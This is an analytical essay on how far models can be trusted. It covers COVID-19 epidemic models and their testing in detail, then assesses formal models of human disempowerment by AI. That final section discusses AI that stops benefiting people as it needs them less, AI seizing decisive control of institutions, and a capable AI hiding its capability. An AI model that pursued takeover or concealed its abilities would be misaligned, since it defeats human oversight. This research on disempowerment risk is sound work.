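The date and the pattern also need separate evidence. If industrial output per person is still rising in the 2030s, the recalibrated model's date will be wrong, but the model's defenders could recalibrate it again and keep the pattern. To test the pattern, researchers need to measure whether extraction costs rise as steeply as World3 assumes and whether efficiency can keep improving faster than demand grows.

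## COVID-19 epidemic models under policy pressure

Unlike World3's critics, the epidemic modellers who advised governments in March 2020 had only days to test their assumptions, and governments acted on their results within a week. Epidemic waves pass in months, so researchers soon had data to compare with the models. The comparison is still difficult, because people and governments changed their behaviour partly in response to the models.

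### The basic equations and Report 9

Most epidemic models extend a scheme from 1927, in which S is the share of people who are still susceptible and I is the share who are infectious:

dS/dt = −bSI

dI/dt = bSI − gI

Here b is the rate at which an infectious person infects others when everyone is susceptible, and g is the rate at which infectious people recover or die. The ratio b/g is the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people each infectious person infects at the start. As people become immune, the current reproduction number, R, falls to R₀ × S, and infections decline once R is below 1. If R₀ is 2.4, this happens when 58% of people have been infected. Many people are still infectious at that point, so the total infected reaches 88% before the epidemic ends.

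Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, better known as Report 9, on 16 March 2020. They used an agent-based model called CovidSim, which Imperial had adapted from its earlier model of pandemic influenza. Simulated people live in households, go to schools and workplaces, and infect each other there and in the wider community. The central value for R₀ was 2.4. The table shows results for Great Britain.

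| Scenario | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: people with symptoms isolate, their households quarantine, and over-70s limit their contacts | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: everyone limits contacts, and schools and universities close, whenever intensive care fills up | 8,700 in one version | Within capacity |

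The first figure is easy to check without CovidSim. Great Britain had about 65 million people, and Report 9 assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die. If 88% caught the virus, about 515,000 would die. With an R₀ of 2.0 or 2.6, the ends of the range in Report 9, the simple equations give 466,000 or 529,000. The figure therefore depends mainly on the fatality rate and on the assumption, which Report 9 called unlikely, that nobody changes their behaviour. R₀ and the details of the simulation have little effect on it.

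The intensive care figure in the second row mattered more for policy because it implied that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals. Ferguson and colleagues had recently doubled their estimate of how many patients would need intensive care, after seeing data from Italy and the UK. Halving the estimate would still leave demand at about four times capacity, so the conclusion did not depend on the revision.

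The British government announced voluntary restrictions on the day Report 9 appeared and a mandatory lockdown a week later. According to the government's page for the report, the modelling had informed policy "in recent weeks" and had not yet been peer-reviewed. Ferguson later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that his group was never the only source of advice. But in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's report on political decision-making, Hallett (2025) quotes Leon Danon, a modeller from Bristol. Danon thought that Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the government's modelling group, SPI-M-O, and that the advice would have been more robust if a broader group had contributed from the start.

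### Testing CovidSim

Many programmers criticised Imperial's code when it became public. In June 2020 Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the analysis and certified that he could reproduce the report's results. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files needed to repeat this. A separate team from Amsterdam, London and Poznań reproduced the original results exactly, but only in one cloud-computing environment, and their attempt on a Linux machine failed. The newer version of the program averages over several random runs and gives 9,500 deaths instead of 8,700 for the suppression scenario in the table. Coding errors therefore don't seem to explain the report's conclusions.

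The same team then tested the assumptions about numbers. CovidSim has 940 input parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccines, play no part in these scenarios. With advice from Imperial, the team explored 60 of them and kept the 19 that had the most effect. They gave each a range and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other:

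- the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious
- how far social distancing reduces contacts
- the delay before people with symptoms isolate

In the scenario with 8,700 deaths, the average across the runs was almost twice that number, and a few runs predicted five or six times as many. The standard deviation averaged 19.5% of the mean for the inputs and was 61% of the mean for predicted deaths, so the model amplified uncertainty about threefold. In the other scenario, which had a higher R₀ and looser triggers for restrictions, it amplified uncertainty twofold.

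Threefold amplification is hard to avoid when many uncertain inputs act together. A model that simply multiplied 19 independent inputs with the same spread would amplify it about fivefold. More seriously, the UK's actual deaths lay mostly outside the predicted range in both scenarios. The team had held R₀ and the triggers for restrictions fixed, and varying the other inputs could not make up for that. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* (Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues, 2021) applied similar methods to an individual-based model of ways to lift restrictions, where chance adds to the uncertainty about the inputs.

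Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reported in the *BMJ* in 2020 that CovidSim would have forecast the first wave well with an R₀ of about 3.5. Raising R₀ from 2.4 to 3.5 only increases the share of people infected from 88% to 97% in an epidemic that nobody tries to stop, but it has a much larger effect in the first weeks. After four rounds of transmission, which take about 26 days at Report 9's average of 6.5 days per round, one case leads to 33 new cases if R₀ is 2.4 and 150 if it is 3.5.

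Rice and colleagues also found that adding school closures to some mitigation policies increased total deaths in the model. Closing schools for a limited time prevents infections among children and young adults, who rarely die of the disease. These groups are still susceptible when schools reopen, and a later wave of infections also reaches older people. The result assumes that restrictions end before a vaccine arrives. The UK began vaccinating people in December 2020, so postponing an infection could save a life, and the model's long-run total was a poor guide to whether closures were worthwhile.

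### How much did lockdowns do?

After the first wave, modellers tried to work out what had ended it. Seth Flaxman and colleagues, also at Imperial, published the best-known estimate in *Nature* in June 2020. They inferred infections in 11 European countries from later deaths and allowed R to change only on the dates when governments introduced measures. They estimated that lockdowns reduced transmission by 81% and that all the measures together had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May.

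Governments introduced several measures within days of each other, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The UK moved from voluntary distancing to closing schools and then to a lockdown in one week. Deaths follow infections by about three weeks on average, but the delay varies by more than a week from person to person, so a sudden fall in infections produces a gradual fall in deaths. A model can therefore fit the deaths about equally well whether it attributes most of the fall in infections to one measure or to another.

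Kristian Soltesz and colleagues made this objection in *Nature* later that year. They pointed to Sweden, which had no lockdown. The model attributed most of the fall in transmission there to a ban on public events, but estimated that such bans had little effect elsewhere. Flaxman and colleagues had already acknowledged that lockdown was the only measure whose effect they could separate from the others, and in their reply they stood by their finding that its effect was large.

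In 2021 Vincent Chin and colleagues compared three models on data from 14 European countries. In the first, by Flaxman and colleagues, R depends on government measures. In the second, also from Imperial, R depends on how much people move around, as measured by mobile phone data. The third combines both. Lockdown was the most effective measure in the first model, had little or no benefit in the second and had no consistent effect in the third. The second fitted the data best. Chin and colleagues concluded that the estimated effects were not robust.

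The comparison shows that the estimated effect of lockdowns depends on the model, but it does not show that lockdowns did little. Lockdowns work mainly by keeping people at home, so a model that already includes movement may leave little for lockdown to explain, even if lockdown caused much of the fall in movement. The second model fits better because movement predicts transmission well, but this does not explain why people moved less.

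In *Did COVID-19 infections decline before UK lockdown?*, Wood (2020) reconstructed the daily number of fatal infections from deaths, with as few assumptions about the reproduction number R as possible. Fatal infections were probably already falling before the lockdown began. The model by Flaxman and colleagues gave the same answer for the UK once Wood relaxed its assumptions about how R could change. Its original estimate of when infections began to fall therefore came partly from the assumption that R changes only when a government acts. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue that questionable statistics substantially affected public opinion or policy in several cases. Neither paper shows that infections would have kept falling without a lockdown, since voluntary caution might have faded.

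All of these models show a sharp fall in transmission in March 2020, but they give different estimates of how much of it would have happened without legal restrictions. The decision whether to impose restrictions again depends on that estimate.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a prediction of what is likely to happen, while a scenario is a projection of what would happen under certain conditions, such as schools staying closed. Later events can test a scenario only if those conditions roughly hold. Two American projects collected large numbers of both.

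The COVID-19 Forecast Hub gathered weekly predictions of deaths from dozens of groups. Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated 27 models that had contributed regularly. Only two thirds were more accurate than a simple baseline in which deaths stayed at their recent level. Errors were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead. The most consistently accurate forecast was an ensemble that combined the models' predictions, but combining predictions can't remove an error they all share.

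The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project the same scenarios months ahead. Emily Howerton and colleagues (2023) found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before new variants made them obsolete. While the scenarios' assumptions held, the ensemble of the teams' models was more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the true values about as often as they should.

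The method of combining models affects whether planners can see that the models disagree. Suppose one model projects 100 to 200 deaths and another projects 500 to 600. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 300 to 400, which is unlikely under either model. The Scenario Hub's ensemble instead pooled the probabilities, which in this case would keep both original ranges and give each half the weight.

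The UK's Omicron scenarios show how a scenario can mislead even when the government follows the policy it assumes. On 11 December 2021, modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published scenarios for England that assumed no restrictions beyond those already announced and projected between 24,700 and 74,800 deaths from December to the end of April. A week later, SPI-M-O described scenarios in which deaths peaked at between 600 and 6,000 a day.

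England added no further restrictions. According to the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, more than 30,000 people died with COVID-19 across the UK between November 2021 and June 2022. This figure covers a larger area and a longer period, so the outcome was near the bottom of the first range. Deaths peaked at an average of fewer than 300 a day, far below the second range. A major reason was that Omicron proved less severe than the Delta variant, while the main scenarios had assumed similar severity. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, said publicly at the time that modellers generally model what policy teams ask them to. A minister who sees only scenarios that would require action can't tell how likely it is that none is needed.

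The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers often did not understand the difference between forecasts and scenarios. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios as part of its public case for a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, the press and some politicians criticised the modellers for failed predictions. The Inquiry recommends preparing a short course on modelling that officials and ministers could take at the start of an emergency.

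### When people respond to the model

Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths applied to a world in which nobody reacted to the epidemic. People did react, partly because of the figure itself, so comparing it with the actual number of deaths is not a sound way to score the report. *The coronavirus response*, a critique of Imperial's modelling, describes the report's main graph as a comparison "without-and-with interventions". Interventions did take place, so nobody can directly check the projection without them.

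Even without a government or a published model, people would probably have become more careful as deaths rose. A simple equation shows how much this could matter:

R = R₀/(1 + d/d₀)

Here d is the number of deaths a day, and d₀ is the number at which people halve their risky contacts. If we ignore delays and immunity, infections stop growing when R reaches 1, which happens when d = d₀(R₀ − 1). If R₀ is 2.4 and d₀ is 100, an invented value, deaths settle at 140 a day, or about 51,000 a year. This is a tenth of Report 9's figure, although R₀ and the fatality rate are the same. According to the Inquiry, Ferguson explained that few models are designed to predict such changes in behaviour because nobody understands them well enough to quantify them.

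Modellers can test parts of a conditional claim. They can compare the model's early growth with data from before people reacted, or rerun the model later with the contacts people actually had. Howerton and colleagues judged scenarios separately for the periods in which the scenarios' assumptions held. None of these methods measures what would have happened without a response. The claim that a warning prevented a disaster is therefore testable only if the modeller stated beforehand how much people would need to change their behaviour.

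### Would an earlier lockdown have saved 23,000 lives?

The Inquiry's press release, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), states that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the actual one, would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. It adds that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

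In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Edward Knock and colleagues estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% interval from 15,900 to 38,400. Subtracting these limits from 48,600 gives between 10,200 and 32,700 deaths avoided. They estimated that locking down a week later would have raised the total to 132,800. They noted that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions also came earlier.

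Humpherson (2026), the head of the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, objected that the Inquiry's executive summary overstated the result's certainty. He also confirmed with Ferguson that the model had moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the lockdown, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of moving the lockdown alone. Replying for the Inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that the summary had not expressed the uncertainty well enough. He pointed out that the paper itself had been unclear about the voluntary measures, and he stood by the overall finding that earlier action would have saved many thousands of lives.

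Other critics reject the finding itself. The economist David Paton argued in UnHerd (2025) that a reduction of almost half is not credible, because a meta-analysis found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% on average. He also cited Wood's finding that infections were already falling when lockdown began. But both points concern the effect of the legal order. If voluntary measures caused the fall in infections, introducing them a week earlier could still have saved many lives, even if the order added little.

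Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson also object that the model relies on untestable assumptions, including how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions. This is a serious problem because people who had seen fewer deaths might have complied less. Heneghan and Jefferson are wrong to say that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed journal study, since *Science Translational Medicine* published the paper in 2021.

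*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a different model and finds a larger effect. It concludes that acting a week earlier would have led to 74% fewer confirmed cases and 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, and cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Both studies assume that people would have responded to earlier measures much as they responded to the real ones. Their agreement supports the claim that a week matters a great deal while infections are multiplying, but it provides no independent evidence about how people would have behaved.

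### Were governments entitled to act on these models?

In a 2020 paper, the philosophers Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant argued that governments were not justified in imposing COVID-19 lockdowns. They accept that a lockdown can be justified in principle, but argue that a government restricting basic liberties so severely must show, with good evidence, that the restrictions are necessary and do more good than harm. In their view, leaders relied on poorly supported models and uncertain fatality rates, and did too little to obtain better evidence or to count the harm lockdowns would cause.

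Philippe van Basshuysen and Lucie White replied in 2021 that this argument had a weak factual basis. They disputed its claims about fatality rates, the models and the evidence that lockdowns worked. They did not claim to have proved that lockdowns were justified, and thought nobody had yet given a convincing answer either way.

Part of the disagreement is about what a government should do while it waits for better evidence. Winsberg and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who restrict liberty. But choosing to wait also harms people, and the estimate of 132,800 deaths after a further week's delay suggests how many could die. It comes from the kind of model whose reliability is in dispute, so it can't settle the matter. A government could act on weak evidence if it also set an early date for reviewing the restrictions and paid for the data the review would need, such as random testing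 to measure how many people had been infected. This would meet part of Winsberg and colleagues' objection without requiring certainty in the first week.

### From sensitivity analysis to sensitivity auditing

In June 2020 Andrea Saltelli and 21 colleagues published a manifesto in *Nature* on how models can serve society. Their five recommendations apply well beyond epidemics:

- Examine the assumptions, and vary all the uncertain ones together.
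- Resist adding detail that makes a model look more accurate than it is.
- Disclose the interests and values behind the choice of model and of what it measures.
- Consider what happens when people use the numbers, since a precise figure can hide the need for a political judgement.
- Say what is unknown, even if the honest answer is that there is no number.

Researchers had begun to follow the first recommendation. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) mentions global analyses of epidemic models for Italy and France. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions*, about Cornell University, describes how modellers set plausible ranges for the inputs from what they knew in June 2020 and ran the model with 2,000 combinations of them. The simulation was far smaller than a national one, which makes this kind of test much easier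 to repeat under time pressure.

The other recommendations call for what Saltelli and colleagues had named sensitivity auditing in 2013. A sensitivity analysis takes the model and its purpose as given, while an audit also examines who commissioned the model, which question it answers, whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty, and what the model leaves out. An auditor of Report 9 would notice that its results count deaths and hospital beds but not lost schooling or income. Ferguson and colleagues said they had not considered the economic or ethical implications, so the auditor would direct criticism of this omission at a government that treated the report as a complete case for a policy.

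Advisers didn't have time for an audit in March 2020, and critics can use one to delay action indefinitely. But Imperial had built the original version of CovidSim years before the pandemic. In those years, outsiders could have examined its code, its treatment of behaviour and its list of measured harms, leaving only the figures for the new virus to check in the emergency.

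## How much confidence models of human disempowerment warrant

Critics can examine models of human disempowerment before an emergency, whereas outside programmers saw Imperial's code only after the government had acted on its results. Most of the disempowerment models appeared in 2026, and they draw on ideas as different as bargaining theory, voting theory and natural selection.

### Bargaining with an AI that needs people less

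In the bargaining model by Mohseni, the limit on AI's independence comes from what each side can gain from a deal. Humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI keeps the rest. With human support, the AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. Without people it could keep everything, but it would produce only κθ, where θ is its independence. An AI that doesn't care about people therefore gains from a deal only if x is below 1 − θ. People gain only if x is above x_h, the share that leaves them as well off as they were before AI. A deal can benefit both sides only if

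θ < 1 − x_h

This assumes that x_h is also enough to sustain the labour and institutions the AI relies on. Suppose people need a third of the resources. An AI with a capability of 100 and an independence of 0.6 produces 60 alone and almost 67 after giving people slightly more than a third, so it accepts. At an independence of 0.7, it produces 70 alone, so it refuses. Raising capability tenfold multiplies each output by ten and changes neither decision.

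The condition holds for any bargaining rule, because it concerns only whether a mutually beneficial division exists. So does a second theorem, about how much a fully independent AI must care about people. If α is the weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1, a mutually beneficial relationship requires

α > κx_h/(κx_h + b)

where b, about 0.63, is human welfare before AI. If people need a third of the resources, the minimum is 0.35 at a capability of 1, 0.84 at 10 and 0.98 at 100.

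The bargaining rule affects which deal the parties reach. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them useful, or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is better for them. In a sweep of 16,384 combinations of seven parameters, a mutually beneficial deal was possible in 62% of cases, but the parties reached one in only 37% if the AI didn't care about people. On Mohseni's illustrative path of rising capability, an AI that doesn't care about people stops making such deals at an independence of about 0.34, although they remain possible up to 0.67. People do worse still if several interchangeable groups can supply what the AI needs, because the groups undercut each other.

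Mohseni also compared three bargaining rules on a smaller sample. The share of cases with a beneficial deal and no care ranged from 36% to 59%. For AI with independence above 0.8, the median weight it had to give human welfare was 0.96 or 0.97 under all three rules.

These tests don't cover the main premises, as Mohseni acknowledges. The model assumes rather than derives that AI's independence and bargaining power grow with its capability. If the economy kept creating tasks that only people could do, independence might never reach the limit. The claim that AI must care almost perfectly also requires "insatiable goals", meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to people. When Mohseni dropped this premise, the share of cases requiring a weight of at least 0.9 fell from 42% to zero.

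People also have leverage from the damage they could do if talks failed. A fully independent AI with a capability of 100 would give up a third of its resources to avoid losing 40 units of output. At a capability of 1,000, it would refuse the same trade, because 40 units are 4% of its output.

### A terminal state and the path to it

Moon and Boudreaux measure influence by counting coalitions. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question but no two can, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. AI can reduce human influence by replacing members, gaining a vote or choosing which options members see.

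In the terminal state, a single minimal coalition decides everything, but this alone doesn't show that people have lost control. A five-member committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal decisive coalition, which consists of all five members. The coalition's size and membership distinguish this committee from an AI that decides alone.

A list of the ways five people can decide includes majority rule, unanimity and dictatorship by any one of them, but it doesn't show which one a real committee is moving towards. To predict that, a modeller needs a rule for how coalitions change and data on how often they change.

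In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls the end state "hypothetical" and gives three reasons why it might be permanent. The AIs in control would have to decide to return power, people might have lost the skills to take it back, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex. The second and third obstacles could be very large without being permanent. Boudreaux suggests monitoring how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide and how many tasks each AI handles. Several years of such records would show whether real institutions are moving towards the end state, and how fast.

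### When safeguards decide the outcome

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, replace bargaining with natural selection. AI systems in their model make copies of themselves. Each can spend a fraction c of its resources on helping people or use everything for copying. In each cycle there is a probability p of a failure that hits all systems of the same family, after which people restore some of them. People restore a helpful system with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. If people offer no other rewards, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

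p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

Here a is the AI's ability to restore itself relative to people's ability to restore it. Results below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. Helping people works like insurance, because it is a disadvantage in normal times but a benefit after a failure.

With p at 5% and c at 10%, the favoured share is 50% if people never restore the wrong system and the AI can't restore itself. The share falls to 18% if people are 80% accurate, and to zero if they are about 74% accurate. Even with perfect accuracy, it reaches zero once the AI's ability to restore itself is 53% of people's ability to restore it. Helpful behaviour therefore survives only if people target their support accurately and AI still depends on that support. Targeting takes effort, and if everyone benefits from it equally, people who don't make the effort do better, so targeting dies out.

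Lo and Zhao also tested how often selection favours enough helpfulness to sustain the human population. In their baseline ranges, 2.4% of 400,000 random combinations met this condition. Relaxing one of four ranges raised the figure to between 5.5% and 20%, and relaxing all four raised it to 99.7%. These figures depend heavily on the ranges chosen, and Lo and Zhao warn against reading them as probabilities.

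*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a similar problem among users who rely on AI output. In an invented example, checking an answer lowers the checker's payoff by 3 but raises the payoff of each of ten colleagues, including the checker, by 1. If all ten check one answer each, everyone gains 7. But each person's own check leaves them 2 worse off, so nobody checks. Hila argues that individually sensible choices add up to "lock-in", with lower shared standards of knowledge, when communication and institutional norms don't prevent it. In the example, a norm that penalized non-checkers by more than 2 would be enough to prevent it.

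*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who learn by imperfectly copying the most skilled person around them. AI makes copying more accurate but the results more alike. Both effects are stronger for heavy users, who let AI do most of the work, than for light users, who only take its advice. Variation matters because it occasionally produces a more skilled person for everyone to copy. In a mixed population, heavy use takes over even though it slows progress. Light use spreads only if people mostly copy AI habits within their own group. In one run, light use spread when 85% of encounters were reserved for the group, but a test with other settings required more than 90%.

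The advantage of heavy AI use also depends on the task. In the model, average skill after copying equals the skill of the person copied, minus the average error, plus 0.577 times the spread of results. In one of the paper's comparisons, heavy use cuts both the error and the spread by 50%, while light use cuts the error by 20% and the spread by 5%. We calculate from these figures that heavy use gives higher average skill only if the average error without AI is more than 0.87 times the spread. Below that ratio, light use would give higher average skill, even in a mixed population. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical validation, and measuring this ratio would be a good first step toward providing it.

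### Models in which people keep their influence

No published formal model seems to have human influence persisting as its main conclusion, but several include conditions under which it might. Lo and Zhao prove that the human and AI populations both grow without limit if AI can grow quickly on its own and selection favours enough helpfulness. They also show that an AI that depends entirely on people for restoration cannot drive their numbers to zero, because it becomes more vulnerable to failures as they decline. Between these two cases, chance matters; with one set of parameters and one starting point, selection came to favour enough helpfulness within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 random sequences of failures.

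These results concern population size, and a large population can still be powerless. Bond and Kremens find that labour can keep a positive share of income when automation is slow. Income is more closely related to influence than population size is, but people can have an income without a say in decisions.

Some informal optimistic arguments could be turned into models. Mohseni discusses one by the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. In Mohseni's terms, this keeps independence below 1, but people are better off than before only if independence also stays below 1 − x_h.

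The lack of reassuring models is weak evidence of danger. Researchers who worry about disempowerment are more likely to build models of it, and a model that shows little disempowerment is harder to publish. If researchers would have published the same models whether or not society was at risk, the lack of reassuring ones has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of danger.

### The models side by side

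| Model | Conclusion | Assumption that drives it | Tests reported | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohseni | Exchange stops protecting people as AI needs them less | AI's independence grows | Global sweep, three bargaining rules, two kinds of goals | Let people's choices affect independence |
| Moon and Boudreaux | A terminal state exists | Influence means belonging to decisive coalitions | Derivation from the model's structure | Track real institutions over time |
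| Lo and Zhao | Helpful AI survives only with targeted support and dependence | Helping people slows copying | Global sweep, other ranges, coordinated AI | Add a political response |
| Hila | Unchecked delegation locks in | Checking costs the individual and benefits the group | Three ways of scaling up from individuals | Observe checking in real workplaces |
| Zhong and colleagues | Heavy AI use wins unless groups are separate | AI reduces error and variation | Sweeps of AI's effects and group separation | Measure both effects by task |
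| Park and colleagues | Skill collapses above a level of AI capability | People delegate when AI is better | One-at-a-time sweep, a second skill | Vary starting points and parameters together |
| Huang and Vishnoi | Learners end up skilled or fully reliant | People delegate when AI is better | Eight variants, one at a time | Combine the variants |
| EleutherAI | Uncooperative AI work can become common | Such work spreads itself | Random sampling of seven parameters | Search for failures with three or more causes |
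| Sahoo | Institutions lose the capacity to contest AI | Lost capacity never returns | Three parameter settings | Add rebuilding |

### How independent the models are

Nine models amount to far fewer than nine separate pieces of evidence because several share similar assumptions. One group is about what people gain by delegating to AI. In the models by Park and colleagues and by Huang and Vishnoi, people delegate more when AI outperforms them. In those by Hila and by Zhong and colleagues, people move towards whatever way of using AI has worked well for themselves or others. Another group, Mohseni's results on competing AI variants and Lo and Zhao's model, is about what AI gains by helping people, and assumes that AI systems spread faster if they keep more resources for themselves.

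In these models, institutions rarely respond to the danger. In Lo and Zhao's model, people's habits change only over human generations, as those with more successful habits leave more descendants, while AI goes through 25 to 120 generations in each human generation. A law could change human behaviour much faster. Hila's model includes norms, and one part of Mohseni's analysis lets people halt the transition to independent AI. In a worked example with an AI that doesn't care about people, they halt it in 65% of the cases examined, even though an enforceable promise from the AI would have left both sides better off. This response works only if people know how capable the AI is, and Mohseni shows that a capable AI may gain by hiding its capability.

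The models may also share assumptions that AI assistants suggested to different researchers. Mohseni used Anthropic's Claude for mathematical analysis and drafting, and Lo and Zhao used Claude and ChatGPT to check and extend their model. Shared assumptions are a greater concern than mistakes in the proofs, which readers can check.

### What the models leave out

Jedlička mostly criticises gradual scenarios described in words, but much of his criticism also applies to these models. He stresses organised resistance, and also that countries have different institutions and will adopt AI at different speeds, so disempowerment may not be global. He also criticises Ishizaki and Sugiyama's formal model of self-improving AI for assuming "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

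Differences between countries could make the outcome better or worse. Suppose that each of three blocs has an independent 50% chance of losing control to AI. If the loss is global only when it happens in all three, the probability of a global loss is 12.5%. If a loss in any one bloc spreads to the others, the probability is 87.5%. Resistance can also fail. Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, but he concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact.

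Modellers would probably answer that a simple model isolates one mechanism, and that adding politics would hide it. Lo and Zhao say they designed their framework to isolate evolutionary incentives, and describe its thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts". This is a good defence of a claim about the direction of a mechanism's effect, but not of a claim that the effect will prevail, because that also depends on whatever counteracts it.

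Mohseni argues that laws protecting people after they have lost their leverage need an enforcer, and that if the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. But this argument only covers the period after that loss, and institutions could act earlier to preserve people's leverage.

### A grading rule

Grading individual claims is better than grading whole models, because one paper can contain both a solid proof and a doubtful number. Starting with direction, the requirements below build on one another, and a proof can replace a sweep wherever the proof's assumptions hold.

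| Kind of claim | Tests it should pass | Claims that pass |
|---|---|---|
| A bad state exists | It survives small added terms, such as random switching, and a different form of the equations | The low-skill state in models of delegation |
| A change pushes towards it | The sign stays the same in a global sweep and in a model with different auxiliaries, and the effect vanishes without the core mechanism | AI that needs people less has less incentive to benefit them |
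| A threshold has a given value | The value stays within a useful range across equations, rules and starting points, and its inputs come from data | None |
| It happens by a given date | Data support the speeds and the starting point, and the model includes a human response with a realistic delay | None |
| It has a given probability | Evidence supports the distributions of the inputs and the weights of rival models | None |

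Moon and Boudreaux's framework has a terminal state, but that state would count as lasting only if it also survived small disturbances, such as an occasional election that returns some decisions to people. The thresholds fail for different reasons. Mohseni's threshold changes with the share people need, Park and colleagues' threshold changes with people's starting skill, and the separation between groups that Zhong and colleagues require changes with their settings. A regulator can still use the formula θ < 1 − x_h to decide what to measure. Sahoo's dates come from a model without recovery. EleutherAI found that 35% of sampled worlds stay below its risk threshold, but this result depends heavily on how it sampled one parameter.

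### The best-supported robust theorem

The claim about incentives can be stated as a robust theorem. If AI systems benefit people only because people supply something the systems need, then, other things equal, the incentive to benefit people weakens as that need shrinks, and it can disappear while some of the need remains.

The first part is close to common sense. Two quite different models support the second, which is less obvious. In Mohseni's model, if people need a third of the resources, an AI that doesn't care about them stops offering acceptable terms once its independence reaches 0.67. In Lo and Zhao's, at the values used above, selection stops favouring helpfulness when AI can restore itself about half as well as people can. Lo and Zhao's AI systems don't bargain or plan, so the result doesn't depend on treating AI as a rational negotiator. However, both models assume that benefiting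 people requires the AI to give something up.

The theorem doesn't apply if the AI cares enough about people for their own sake, if people can penalize it heavily enough, or if they still hold other things it needs. In Lo and Zhao's model, every system stays helpful, however well it can restore itself, if its rewards at least offset what it loses by helping.

Some indirect evidence comes from relationships between people. Mohseni cites research by the political scientist Michael Ross to support the view that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. The models describe a similar mechanism, since a government that needs its citizens less has less reason to serve them. But citizens can vote, strike or revolt, and states with large oil revenues differ from others in many ways.

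A reader can therefore be fairly confident in the theorem and still doubt that society is heading for disempowerment, because no model shows that the theorem's conditions will hold. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still requires people. If that amount stayed the same while AI became more capable, the theorem would give no reason to expect that AI's incentive to benefit people would weaken.
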